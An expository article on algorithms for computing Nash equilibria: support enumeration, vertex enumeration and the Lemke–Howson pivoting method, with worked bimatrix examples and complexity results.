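# Computing Nash equilibria: support enumeration, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, and reductions between games with many players and games with two

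## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what must a program find to compute one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player could do better by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950, and it became a standard tool of economics. Two-player games have had an exact algorithm since the 1960s, but games with three or more players call for other methods. Complexity theorists have strong evidence that no method is fast on every game, even with two players.

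### A game as a table

A game in normal form has a set of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of pure strategies. The extensive form, a tree of moves with chance events and hidden information, suits a game like poker better. A two-player game in normal form is called a bimatrix game because two matrices describe it completely, A for player 1's payoffs and B for player 2's.

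The game below comes from *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021). Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time. Each cell shows player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Row 1 against Left is an equilibrium. If player 2 plays Left, player 1 gets 3 from row 1, 2 from row 2 and 0 from row 3. If player 1 plays row 1, player 2 gets 3 from Left and 2 from Right. In every other cell, at least one player would gain by switching. For example, at row 2 and Right, player 1 would switch to row 3 and get 6 instead of 5.

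Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Its support is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability. The players draw independently, and each cares about expected payoff, the average over all cells weighted by their probabilities. Suppose player 2 plays Left with probability 1/3 and Right with probability 2/3. Row 1 then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3, row 2 gives 2·(1/3) + 5·(2/3) = 4, and row 3 gives 6·(2/3) = 4. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others play, so rows 2 and 3 are both best responses to player 2's mixed strategy.

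If player 1 now plays row 2 with probability 3/5 and row 3 with probability 2/5, Left gives player 2 an expected payoff of 2·(3/5) + 3·(2/5) = 12/5, and Right gives 4·(3/5) = 12/5. Neither player can improve, so this pair of mixed strategies is a second equilibrium. In general, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player, each a best response to the others.

### Why a proof of existence is not a method

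Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ, so one player always wants to switch. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies.

Nash's proof defines a rule for adjusting all players' mixed strategies at once. The rule raises the probability of each pure strategy by the amount the player would gain by switching to it, or by zero if switching would bring no gain. It then divides the player's probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to 1. At least one pure strategy that the player currently uses has a payoff no higher than the player's average. Its probability gets no addition, so the division shrinks it unless none of the player's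 pure strategies got an addition. If the rule leaves every player's strategy unchanged, then no player can gain by switching to a pure strategy, so the strategies form an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such strategies exist, because the rule is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself.

Brouwer's theorem does not show where that point lies, and repeating the rule need not lead there. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time. If both start at 55 per cent heads, one application of the rule puts player 1 at 58.7 per cent and player 2 at 49.5, and a second puts them at 58.1 and 42.3, further from the equilibrium than they started. Kitchens (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, sorts all games of this size into three classes by how Nash's map behaves on them, and places matching pennies in the class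 he calls elliptic. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that after seven decades of attempts nobody knows of any adjustment rule that is quick to compute at each step and converges to an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, note that Nash's argument is nonconstructive and leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists.

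### The best-response condition

A program can use the fact that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best response.

The proof takes two lines. Let uᵢ be the expected payoff of player 1's row i against player 2's strategy, let u be the largest of these numbers, and let xᵢ be the probability that player 1 gives to row i. Then

Σ xᵢuᵢ = u − Σ xᵢ(u − uᵢ).

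No term in the last sum is negative, so player 1 earns at most u, and earns exactly u only if uᵢ = u for every row with xᵢ > 0. The argument works for any number of players if uᵢ is the payoff of pure strategy i against the other players' mixed strategies.

Mixing therefore never raises a player's payoff above what the best pure strategy would bring. In the second equilibrium above, player 1 would earn 4 from row 2 alone, from row 3 alone or from any blend of the two. The blend of 3/5 and 2/5 matters only because it keeps player 2 indifferent between Left and Right. This makes the computation possible, because each player's probabilities come from equations about the opponent's payoffs.

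A program cannot try every mixed strategy, because mixed strategies form a continuum, but it can try every pair of supports, because there are finitely many. In the example, player 1's three rows have seven nonempty subsets and player 2's two columns have three, so any equilibrium has one of 21 pairs of supports. Once the program fixes a pair, the remaining conditions on the probabilities are linear. Each player's probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1, strategies outside the support have probability zero, all strategies in the support have the same expected payoff, and no strategy outside it has a higher one.

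Once the supports are fixed, Daskalakis (2015) combines these conditions into a single linear program, which computers can solve quickly, in *Lecture 4* of a course on games and computation. The hard part is guessing the supports, because a game with m rows and n columns has roughly 2^(m+n) support pairs to try. The same argument shows that a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. A program can therefore print an exact answer as fractions, which is not always possible for three-player games.

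### Checking a proposed equilibrium

To check whether a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, it is enough to compare each player's expected payoff with the payoff of each of that player's pure strategies against the other player's strategy. The definition also covers deviations to mixed strategies, of which there are infinitely many. But a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, so if any deviation is profitable, some pure deviation is too.

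Checking the pair above requires five payoffs, one for each row and column. Player 1's payoff is 4, and the three rows give 3, 4 and 4. Player 2's payoff is 12/5, and both columns give 12/5. Neither player can do better by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Rounding the probabilities makes the equilibrium slightly inexact. If player 2 plays 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, player 1 gets 4.01 from row 2, 4.02 from row 3 and 4.014 from the mixed strategy, so switching to row 3 gains 0.006. In a game with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, checking whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium takes a few million multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. With more players, each average payoff is taken over every combination of the others' strategies, so the work grows with the payoff table but stays modest relative to the table's size.

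### Why zero-sum games are easy

In a zero-sum game the two payoffs in each cell add to zero, so whatever player 1 wins, player 2 loses. Here no guessing of supports is necessary. Keep player 1's payoffs from the example and let player 2 now receive their negatives. Player 2 wants to hold player 1's best available payoff, v, as low as possible. With y₁ and y₂ for the probabilities of Left and Right, the problem is:

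minimise v, subject to
3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ v,
2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ v,
6y₂ ≤ v,
y₁ + y₂ = 1, with y₁ and y₂ not negative.

Each of the first three lines keeps one row's payoff at or below v. The objective and constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program. The first line alone requires v to be at least 3, and playing Left with certainty achieves 3. Player 1 has a matching program, which chooses probabilities for the rows to maximise the payoff u guaranteed against both columns. The most Player 1 can guarantee is also 3, by playing row 1.

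The two answers agree because each program is the dual of the other, the companion program that linear programming theory defines for every linear program. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) shows how the equality of their optimal values yields the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928. The equality also makes the pair of strategies an equilibrium. Player 1 can guarantee 3 and player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more than 3, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

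The argument fails at its first step when player 2 has the original payoff matrix B, because player 2 then has no reason to minimize player 1's payoff. In the second equilibrium, player 1 earns 4, more than the 3 to which player 2 could have limited him.

The algebra shows where the linearity goes. Let u be the best payoff that any row offers player 1 against player 2's strategy y, and w the best that any column offers player 2 against player 1's strategy x. The sum of the amounts that the two players could gain by deviating is

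u + w − xᵀ(A + B)y,

where the last term is the total expected payoff of both players. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria. In a zero-sum game A + B is zero, the last term vanishes, and a program has only to minimise u + w under linear constraints. In a general-sum game, one without that restriction, the last term multiplies player 1's unknown probabilities by player 2's, and the problem is no longer linear.

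In general, no linear program can have the equilibria of a general-sum game as its set of solutions. If two points solve a linear program, so does the point halfway between them. Halfway between the two equilibria found so far, player 1 plays the three rows with probabilities 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5, and player 2 plays Left with probability 2/3. Rows 1 and 2 then give player 1 an expected payoff of 3, and row 3 gives only 2, so the halfway point is not an equilibrium because player 1 still sometimes plays row 3.

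### Four different tasks

"Computing the equilibrium" can mean several things, and these differ in the example because it has three equilibria. Two are described above. In the third, player 1 plays rows 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and player 2 plays Left with probability 2/3. The expected payoffs to players 1 and 2 are 3 and 3 in the pure equilibrium, 3 and 8/3 in the third, and 4 and 12/5 in the one where player 1 mixes rows 2 and 3.

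A program that needs only one equilibrium can stop at any of the three, and Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one exists. To find all of them, it must also rule out every remaining possibility to show that there is no fourth. Some games have infinitely many equilibria, typically because of ties between payoffs, and the output must then describe whole regions of strategies.

To find the best equilibrium, one must first decide what "best" means. The equilibrium with rows 2 and 3 has the largest total payoff, 6.4 against 6 for the pure one, but the pure one gives the worse-off player more. Finding an equilibrium with a required property is a different problem from finding any equilibrium, because one with that property may not exist. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether equilibria with certain natural properties exist is NP-complete,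 so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm for it. They also show that for some properties no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the best value unless P = NP, and that counting a game's equilibria is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

The remaining task is to find an ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rounded strategies above qualify with ε = 0.001 once player 1's payoffs are divided by 6, their largest value. Strategies with a small ε may not be close to an exact equilibrium. If both players in the example choose among their strategies with equal probability, each can gain 1/3 by deviating. Dividing player 1's payoffs by 6 and player 2's by 4 reduces these gains to 1/18 and 1/12, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/12. But player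 1 is then mixing row 1 with row 3, which does not happen in any equilibrium of the game.

Approximate equilibria with large ε are easy to find. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a method by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou that guarantees a scaled ε of at most 1/2 in any two-player game. The method picks any row, finds player 2's best response to it, and then finds player 1's best response to that column. Player 2 plays the column, and player 1 plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. Player 1's second row is a best response and the first loses at most 1, so player 1's expected loss is at most 1/2. Player 2's column is a best response to the first row, which player 1 plays half the time, so player 2's expected loss is also at most 1/2. Starting from row 2 in the example, the method picks Right, then row 3,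 and ends with a scaled ε of 1/8.

Lowering the guarantee has taken much more effort. The best figure for a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size, was 1/3 until Li and Li lowered it to about 0.30954. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed their algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding figure for three players as 1/2, and the known guarantees approach 1 as players are added. A guarantee of 1 is empty, since no deviation can gain more than the whole range of payoffs. Even 0.31 is a loose standard for anyone who wants to know how a game should be played, because a player could be giving up nearly a third of that range.

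## How does support enumeration find the equilibria of a two-player game?

Support enumeration is the method of trying pairs of supports one at a time. The version that von Stengel sets out finds every equilibrium of a game that is free of certain ties between payoffs. It considers only supports of equal size. For each size k, and for each choice of k rows and k columns, the program does the following:

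1. Find probabilities for the k columns, adding up to 1, that give player 1 the same expected payoff u from each of the k rows.
2. Find probabilities for the k rows, adding up to 1, that give player 2 the same expected payoff v from each of the k columns.
3. Discard the pair if either set of equations has no solution or if any probability is negative.
4. Compute the payoffs of all rows and columns outside the supports. Discard the pair if a row pays player 1 more than u or a column pays player 2 more than v. Otherwise, output the two strategies.

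Steps 1 and 2 each involve k + 1 linear equations in k + 1 unknowns (the k probabilities and the common payoff), so a pair of supports usually yields a single candidate. Step 4 is necessary because the strategies in a support can all give the same payoff while some strategy outside it gives a higher one.

### A worked example

The game below comes from *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic and Extensive Form* (von Stengel, 2011). It differs from the earlier three-row game only in two of player 2's payoffs.

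| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

There are six pairs of supports with one strategy each and three with two strategies each. Three of the nine pass every test.

| Rows | Columns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Equilibrium |
| 1 | Right | Row 3 pays player 1 6 instead of 3 |
| 2 | Left | Row 1 pays player 1 3 instead of 2 |
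| 2 | Right | Row 3 pays player 1 6 instead of 5 |
| 3 | Left | Row 1 pays player 1 3 instead of 0 |
| 3 | Right | Left pays player 2 3 instead of 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Both | Equilibrium |
| 1 and 3 | Both | Row 2 pays player 1 more, and one probability is negative |
| 2 and 3 | Both | Equilibrium |

One possible support for player 1 is rows 1 and 2. If player 2 plays Left with probability y₁ and Right with probability y₂, these rows give player 1 the same expected payoff when 3 = 2y₁ + 5y₂, so y₁ = 2/3 and y₂ = 1/3. Both rows then give 3, and row 3 gives only 2. If player 1 plays rows 1 and 2 with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the columns give player 2 the same expected payoff when 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 2x₁ + 6x₂, so x₁ = 4/5 and x₂ = 1/5. The pair ((4/5, 1/5, 0), (2/3, 1/3)) is therefore an equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 to player 1 and 14/5 to player 2.

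The same steps for rows 2 and 3 give ((0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3)), with payoffs of 4 and 8/3. The remaining equilibrium is ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)), in which player 1 plays row 1, player 2 plays Left, and both get 3. Player 2's probabilities in all three equilibria match those in the earlier game because they depend only on player 1's payoffs.

Rows 1 and 3 fail for two reasons. First, they give player 1 the same payoff only when 3 = 6y₂, so player 2 must play each column with probability 1/2. Each row then gives 3, but row 2 gives 3.5, so player 1 would switch to it. Second, no mixture of rows 1 and 3 can make player 2 indifferent, because Left gives her more than Right against each of them. Solving 3x₁ + 3x₃ = 2x₁ + x₃ with x₁ + x₃ = 1 gives x₁ = 2 and x₃ = −1, which are not probabilities.

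### Why supports of equal size are enough

The program did not test, for example, all three rows against both columns. Player 2 chooses only one number, the probability of Right, and rows 1 and 2 give Player 1 the same payoff only when it is 1/3. At that probability, rows 1 and 2 each give 3, while row 3 gives 2. Three rows could tie for best only if their payoffs happened to be equal at the same probability.

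In a nondegenerate game, no mixed strategy of either player has more pure best responses than the size of its support. In an equilibrium, player 1's support is no larger than the set of pure best responses to player 2's strategy, by the best-response condition, and that set is no larger than player 2's support, by nondegeneracy. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that player 2's support is no larger than player 1's, so the two supports have the same size.

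A nondegenerate game also has at most one equilibrium for each pair of supports. Suppose two different strategies of player 2 used the same k columns and made the same k rows best responses. If we moved along the straight line through the two strategies and past one of them, the k rows would still have equal payoffs, and eventually either a column's probability would fall to zero or another row would also become a best response. Player 1 would then have more best responses than player 2 has columns in use, which is impossible in a nondegenerate game. The game therefore has finitely many equilibria, and support enumeration lists them all.

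### What goes wrong when payoffs tie

Suppose that player 2 gets 3 instead of 2 at row 1 and Right. Both columns are now best responses to row 1, so the game is degenerate. Row 1 is still a best response for player 1 whenever Right has a probability of at most 1/3, so row 1 forms an equilibrium with each of these infinitely many mixtures of columns. The program finds the two extreme ones, with Right at probability 0 and at 1/3, and the separate equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, but it misses the equilibria between the extremes.

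A game can also have no equilibrium at all with supports of equal size. Here is one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

In every equilibrium, player 1 plays row 1 and player 2 plays Left with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A program that requires positive probabilities on k rows and k columns finds none of these equilibria. If step 3 allows zeros, the program finds the two extreme equilibria, where Left has probability 1/3 or 2/3, because it can take rows 1 and 2 as a support and give row 2 probability zero.

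Published software has the same limits. QuantEcon's *Computing Nash Equilibria*, the documentation of a Julia package, states that the package's equal-size search is guaranteed to find all equilibria only in nondegenerate games. *Degenerate games*, part of the manual for the Python library Nashpy, gives an example in which two of player 1's three rows are identical. Support enumeration returns two equilibria, each of which puts probability 1/2 on one of the identical rows, but any split of that 1/2 between the two rows is also an equilibrium.

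Such ties have probability zero when every payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution (von Stengel, 1999, *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*), but they are common in payoff tables built from game trees. If player 1 chooses a row that ends the game before player 2 moves, player 2 gets the same payoff in every column of that row, so every column is a best response to it.

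### How many pairs there are

A game with m rows and n columns has C(m+n, n) − 1 pairs of supports of equal size, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Each pair comes from exactly one choice of n of the m + n rows and columns, with the chosen rows as player 1's support and the columns not chosen as player 2's. The sizes match because choosing k rows means choosing n − k columns, which leaves k columns. We subtract 1 because choosing all n columns would leave both supports empty. The three-by-two example has C(5, 2) − 1 = 9 pairs.

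For a game with n strategies per player, there are C(2n, n) − 1 pairs of nonempty supports of equal size, which is 184,755 at n = 10 and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ at n = 20. A program that tested a million pairs per second would finish the smaller game in a fifth of a second and the larger one in 38 hours. Restricting the search to equal sizes removes a little over four fifths of the 1,046,529 pairs of nonempty supports at n = 10, but the count still grows almost as fast as 4ⁿ, so each further strategy per player nearly quadruples the work.

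### Searching the small supports first

A program that needs only one equilibrium can stop at the first pair of supports that passes, so the search order strongly affects its running time. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, order the pairs first by the difference between the two sizes and then by their total. Their program tries all pairs of single strategies, then all pairs of two rows and two columns, and so on. It tries supports of unequal size only if every pair of equal size has failed.

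The search also discards many pairs of supports without solving for any probabilities. It fixes player 1's support first and removes each column that is conditionally dominated, meaning that some other column gives player 2 a strictly higher payoff against every row in that support. No equilibrium with that support can use such a column. If any row in the support is then conditionally dominated given the remaining columns, the search skips the support. Otherwise it goes through player 2's possible supports among the remaining columns, checks the rows again against each one, and solves the linear conditions for an equilibrium only if no row is dominated.

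In the worked example, conditional dominance rules out the support consisting of rows 1 and 3. Left gives player 2 a higher payoff than Right against both rows, so the program eliminates Right. Against Left alone, row 3 gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and row 1 gives 3, so row 3 is conditionally dominated.

Pruning removes far more columns when supports are small, because a column has to pay less than another column against only a few rows. In a game with 300 columns and random payoffs, we can fix two rows and sort the columns by what they pay player 2 against one of the rows, from highest to lowest. The column in place j survives only if it pays more against the other row than all j − 1 columns above it, which has probability 1/j. The expected number of survivors is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300, or about 6.3. That leaves some 15 or 20 pairs of columns to try with those two rows, compared with 44,850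 in the full game.

The pruning never removes an equilibrium and the search eventually covers all support sizes, so the method always finds an equilibrium. It also handles degenerate games, because its linear program allows zero probabilities. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2020), in *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games*, strongly advise using it inside their own method for games whose strategies must be whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints. They cite its speed in practice and the ease of adding further heuristics.

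The worst case is as bad as before. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to n, and player 2 pays player 1 a penny if the numbers match. In the only equilibrium, both players choose all n numbers with equal probability, so the search reaches it only after every smaller balanced pair of supports has failed. Conditional dominance hardly helps, since no strategy is strictly better than another against two or more of the opponent's numbers. The game is zero-sum, so a linear program would solve it quickly.

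Porter and colleagues met a milder form of this difficulty in games with random payoffs. As they made the two players' interests more opposed, the games had fewer equilibria, and the number of strategies in each player's equilibrium support tended towards half the total. With 300 strategies per player, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁸ pairs of supports of size 150. In many of the other families of games they tried, more than half of the games had a pure equilibrium, which the search finds in its first stage. They accept that their success owes as much to the kinds of games researchers study as to the technique.

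### Why random games have small equilibria

*Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (Bárány, Vempala and Vetta, 2007) gives a reason to expect small supports when all payoffs are drawn independently from a uniform or a normal distribution. In a game with n strategies per player, a given cell has player 1's best payoff in its column with probability 1/n and, independently, player 2's best payoff in its row with probability 1/n. There are n² cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is one for every n. The probability that there are none tends to 1/e, about 37 per cent, as n grows.

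The chance of an equilibrium with supports of size two rises as the game grows. For any two fixed rows, each column can be drawn as a point in the plane whose coordinates are player 2's payoffs against those rows. When player 1 mixes the two rows, player 2's best column is the point farthest in a direction set by the probabilities. As the mixture changes, the best column moves along the upper right boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Two columns are both best responses to some mixture exactly when an edge of that boundary joins them.

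Let E be the expected number of such edges. By symmetry, a given pair of columns forms an edge for a given pair of rows with probability E/C(n, 2). The rows form an edge for the columns with the same probability, and the two events are independent because the two players' payoffs are independent. There are C(n, 2)² ways to choose two rows and two columns, so the expected number of equilibria with supports of size two is E². E grows at least in proportion to log n for uniform payoffs and to the square root of log n for normal payoffs.

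The average number of equilibria could be large only because a few games have most of them, so Bárány and colleagues also bound the variance. They show that the probability of finding no equilibrium of size two is at most a constant divided by log n for normal payoffs, and a constant divided by (log n)² for uniform ones. Their search avoids testing every combination of two rows and two columns by computing one convex hull for each pair of rows and one for each pair of columns, then looking for matching edges. With high probability, it runs in O(n³ log log n) time.

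These bounds on the chance of failure shrink too slowly as n grows to guarantee a polynomial average running time. When the search fails, the program must fall back on a general method whose known running-time bounds grow exponentially with n, and dividing an exponential bound by log n leaves it exponential. It was therefore an open question whether any algorithm solves random games in polynomial time on average. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) gives one for games in which every payoff is 0 or 1, for nearly all values of the probability of a 1. This algorithm also looks for pure equilibria first and then for mixed ones of a chosen size.

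Some non-random games, such as the number-matching game, have no exact equilibrium with small supports, but supports of size about (log n)/ε² are always enough for an ε-equilibrium (Briest, Goldberg and Röglin, 2018, *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*).

### Vertex enumeration, for all equilibria

Support enumeration wastes time checking candidates such as the half-and-half mixture for rows 1 and 3, where the payoffs are equal but not the highest. Vertex enumeration, which Vorob'ev suggested in 1958 and Kuhn simplified in 1961, includes the highest-payoff requirement from the start.

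We number the rows 1, 2 and 3, and the columns Left and Right 4 and 5. The labels of a mixed strategy are the numbers of the player's own pure strategies that it does not use and the numbers of the opponent's pure best responses to it. A pair of mixed strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium exactly when the two together have all five labels, because a missing label would mean that a player uses a pure strategy that is not a best response.

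In a nondegenerate game, a mixed strategy can be part of an equilibrium only if it has as many labels as the player has pure strategies. Each player has finitely many such mixed strategies, and player 2 has four in the example.

| Player 2's strategy | Its labels | Player 1's strategy with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 | (4/5, 1/5, 0) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
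| (0, 1) | 3, 4 | None |

Two of player 1's strategies remain to be checked, (0, 1, 0) with labels 1, 3 and 5, and (0, 0, 1) with labels 1, 2 and 4. No strategy of player 2 has the labels that either one is missing, so the list of three equilibria is complete.

For larger games the program finds these points as the corners, or vertices, of two polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. Dividing player 2's probabilities by u, the best payoff that any row gives player 1 against them, changes the upper limit on each row's payoff from u to 1, so u disappears from the inequalities. The strategy (1/3, 2/3), with u = 4, becomes the point (1/12, 1/6). Rows 2 and 3 give exactly 1 there and row 1 gives 3/4, so the point is a corner where the limits for rows 2 and 3 meet. The half-and-half mixture with a payoff of 3 would become (1/6, 1/6), where row 2 gives 7/6, so that point lies outside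 the polytope and the program does not consider it. Player 1's polytope comes from player 2's payoffs in the same way. The scaling requires payoffs that are not negative and not all zero for any strategy of the opponent. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff achieves this without changing the equilibria.

A theorem on polytopes limits each polytope to 4,004 corners at n = 10, compared with 184,755 pairs of supports, and to about 40 million at n = 20, compared with 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs. The limit grows roughly as 2.598ⁿ and the number of pairs almost as 4ⁿ, so von Stengel judges vertex enumeration more efficient than support enumeration. The program need not compare every corner of one polytope with every corner of the other, because each corner's labels determine which labels its partner must have, and the program can look up corners with those labels.

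No method can list all equilibria quickly in every game, since the list itself may be long. Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to n, and both receive 1 if their numbers match and 0 otherwise. Then for every nonempty set of these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose uniformly at random from that set. The game therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, which is more than a million at n = 20. Quint and Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate n × n game has more, but counterexamples exist from n = 6 upwards, and the number of equilibria in them grows roughly as 2.414ⁿ.

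Vertex enumeration also describes the infinite sets of equilibria that arise from ties. In the version of the example where row 1 has two best responses, the strategy (1, 0, 0) has labels 2, 3, 4 and 5, so pairing it with either (1, 0) or (2/3, 1/3) gives all five labels. Every mixture of those two column strategies keeps their shared label 1 and is therefore also an equilibrium with row 1. Winkels and Jansen proved the general rule around 1980. If every pairing of a corner from a group in one polytope with a corner from a group in the other carries all labels, then any mixture of the first group forms an equilibrium with any mixture of the second. All equilibria of the game arise in this way.

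## How does the Lemke–Howson algorithm find an equilibrium?

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published an algorithm that finds one equilibrium. Vertex enumeration computes all the corners of two polytopes and then pairs them up, but the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually visits only some of those corners. It starts from a pair of corners that meets the equilibrium condition but does not represent a pair of strategies. It then moves along the polytopes' edges, one at a time, until it reaches another pair that meets the condition, and this pair is a Nash equilibrium.

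### Two polytopes and five labels

The two polytopes used in vertex enumeration are also called best-response polytopes. In the worked example, with rows 1 to 3 and columns 4 (Left) and 5 (Right), five inequalities define each polytope, one for each pure strategy. The payoffs appear as coefficients in these inequalities, and each inequality is labeled with its strategy's number.

| Label | Player 1's polytope | Player 2's polytope |
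|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≥ 0 | 3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1 |
| 2 | x₂ ≥ 0 | 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1 |
| 3 | x₃ ≥ 0 | 6y₅ ≤ 1 |
| 4 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 | y₄ ≥ 0 |
| 5 | 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 | y₅ ≥ 0 |

A point has a label when the two sides of that inequality are equal, so its labels are still the player's own unplayed strategies and the opponent's best responses. Dividing a point's coordinates by their sum turns them back into probabilities. Only the origin, where all coordinates are zero, represents no strategy.

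| Player 1's corner | Strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | None | 1, 2, 3 |
| (1/3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 |
| (2/7, 1/14, 0) | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | 3, 4, 5 |
| (0, 1/6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 |
| (0, 1/8, 1/4) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1, 4, 5 |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 |

| Player 2's corner | Strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 4, 5 |
| (1/3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 5 |
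| (2/9, 1/9) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 |
| (1/12, 1/6) | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 |
| (0, 1/6) | (0, 1) | 3, 4 |

We call a pair of corners complete if together they have all five labels. Every complete pair is a Nash equilibrium except the pair of origins, which game theorists call the artificial equilibrium. In that pair, player 1's corner has labels 1, 2 and 3, and player 2's has labels 4 and 5. No other complete pair contains an origin. If player 1's corner is the origin, for example, player 2's corner must have labels 4 and 5, so both of its coordinates are zero too.

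### Following a path of edges

In a nondegenerate game, each corner of player 1's polytope has exactly as many labels as there are rows, and each corner of player 2's has as many as there are columns. Moving along an edge from one corner to the next exchanges a single label for another. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Start at the pair of origins and choose any label to drop.
2. Move along the edge that drops this label, in the polytope whose origin has it. The corner at the other end has one new label.
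3. If the new label is the one dropped at the start, stop. The pair is complete.
4. Otherwise, both corners now have the new label. Go to the polytope that did not just move, drop the label there by moving along an edge, and return to step 3.

Each move along an edge is a pivot. If we drop label 2 at the start, the example takes four pivots.

| Pivot | Player who moves | Label dropped | Label picked up | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy |
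|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | (0, 1, 0) | None |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |

The moves follow the players' incentives. Player 1 begins with row 2, and player 2's best response is Right. Row 3 is player 1's best response to Right, so player 1 starts to mix in row 3. When row 3 has probability 2/3, Left is as good as Right for player 2, who then mixes in Left until row 2 is again a best response for player 1.

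The choice of the first label decides which equilibrium the algorithm finds.

| Label dropped at the start | Labels picked up, in order | Equilibrium at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0) |
| 2 | 5, 3, 4, 2 | (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | 4, 1, 3 | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0) |
| 4 | 1, 4 | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0) |
| 5 | 3, 4, 2, 5 | (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) |

None of the five starts leads to the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2, ((4/5, 1/5, 0), (2/3, 1/3)).

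### The same path as arithmetic

A program does not need a list of corners. It gives each inequality with a 1 on the right a slack variable, which measures how far the left side falls short of 1:

s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 − 2x₁ − 6x₂ − x₃
r₁ = 1 − 3y₄ − 3y₅
r₂ = 1 − 2y₄ − 5y₅
r₃ = 1 − 6y₅

Each label has two variables, one in each polytope. Label 2 has x₂ and r₂, for example, and label 5 has s₅ and y₅. A point has a label when its polytope's variable for that label is zero. A complete pair is a solution in which no variable is negative and at least one of each label's two variables is zero. Complementary pivoting is named after this pairing of variables.

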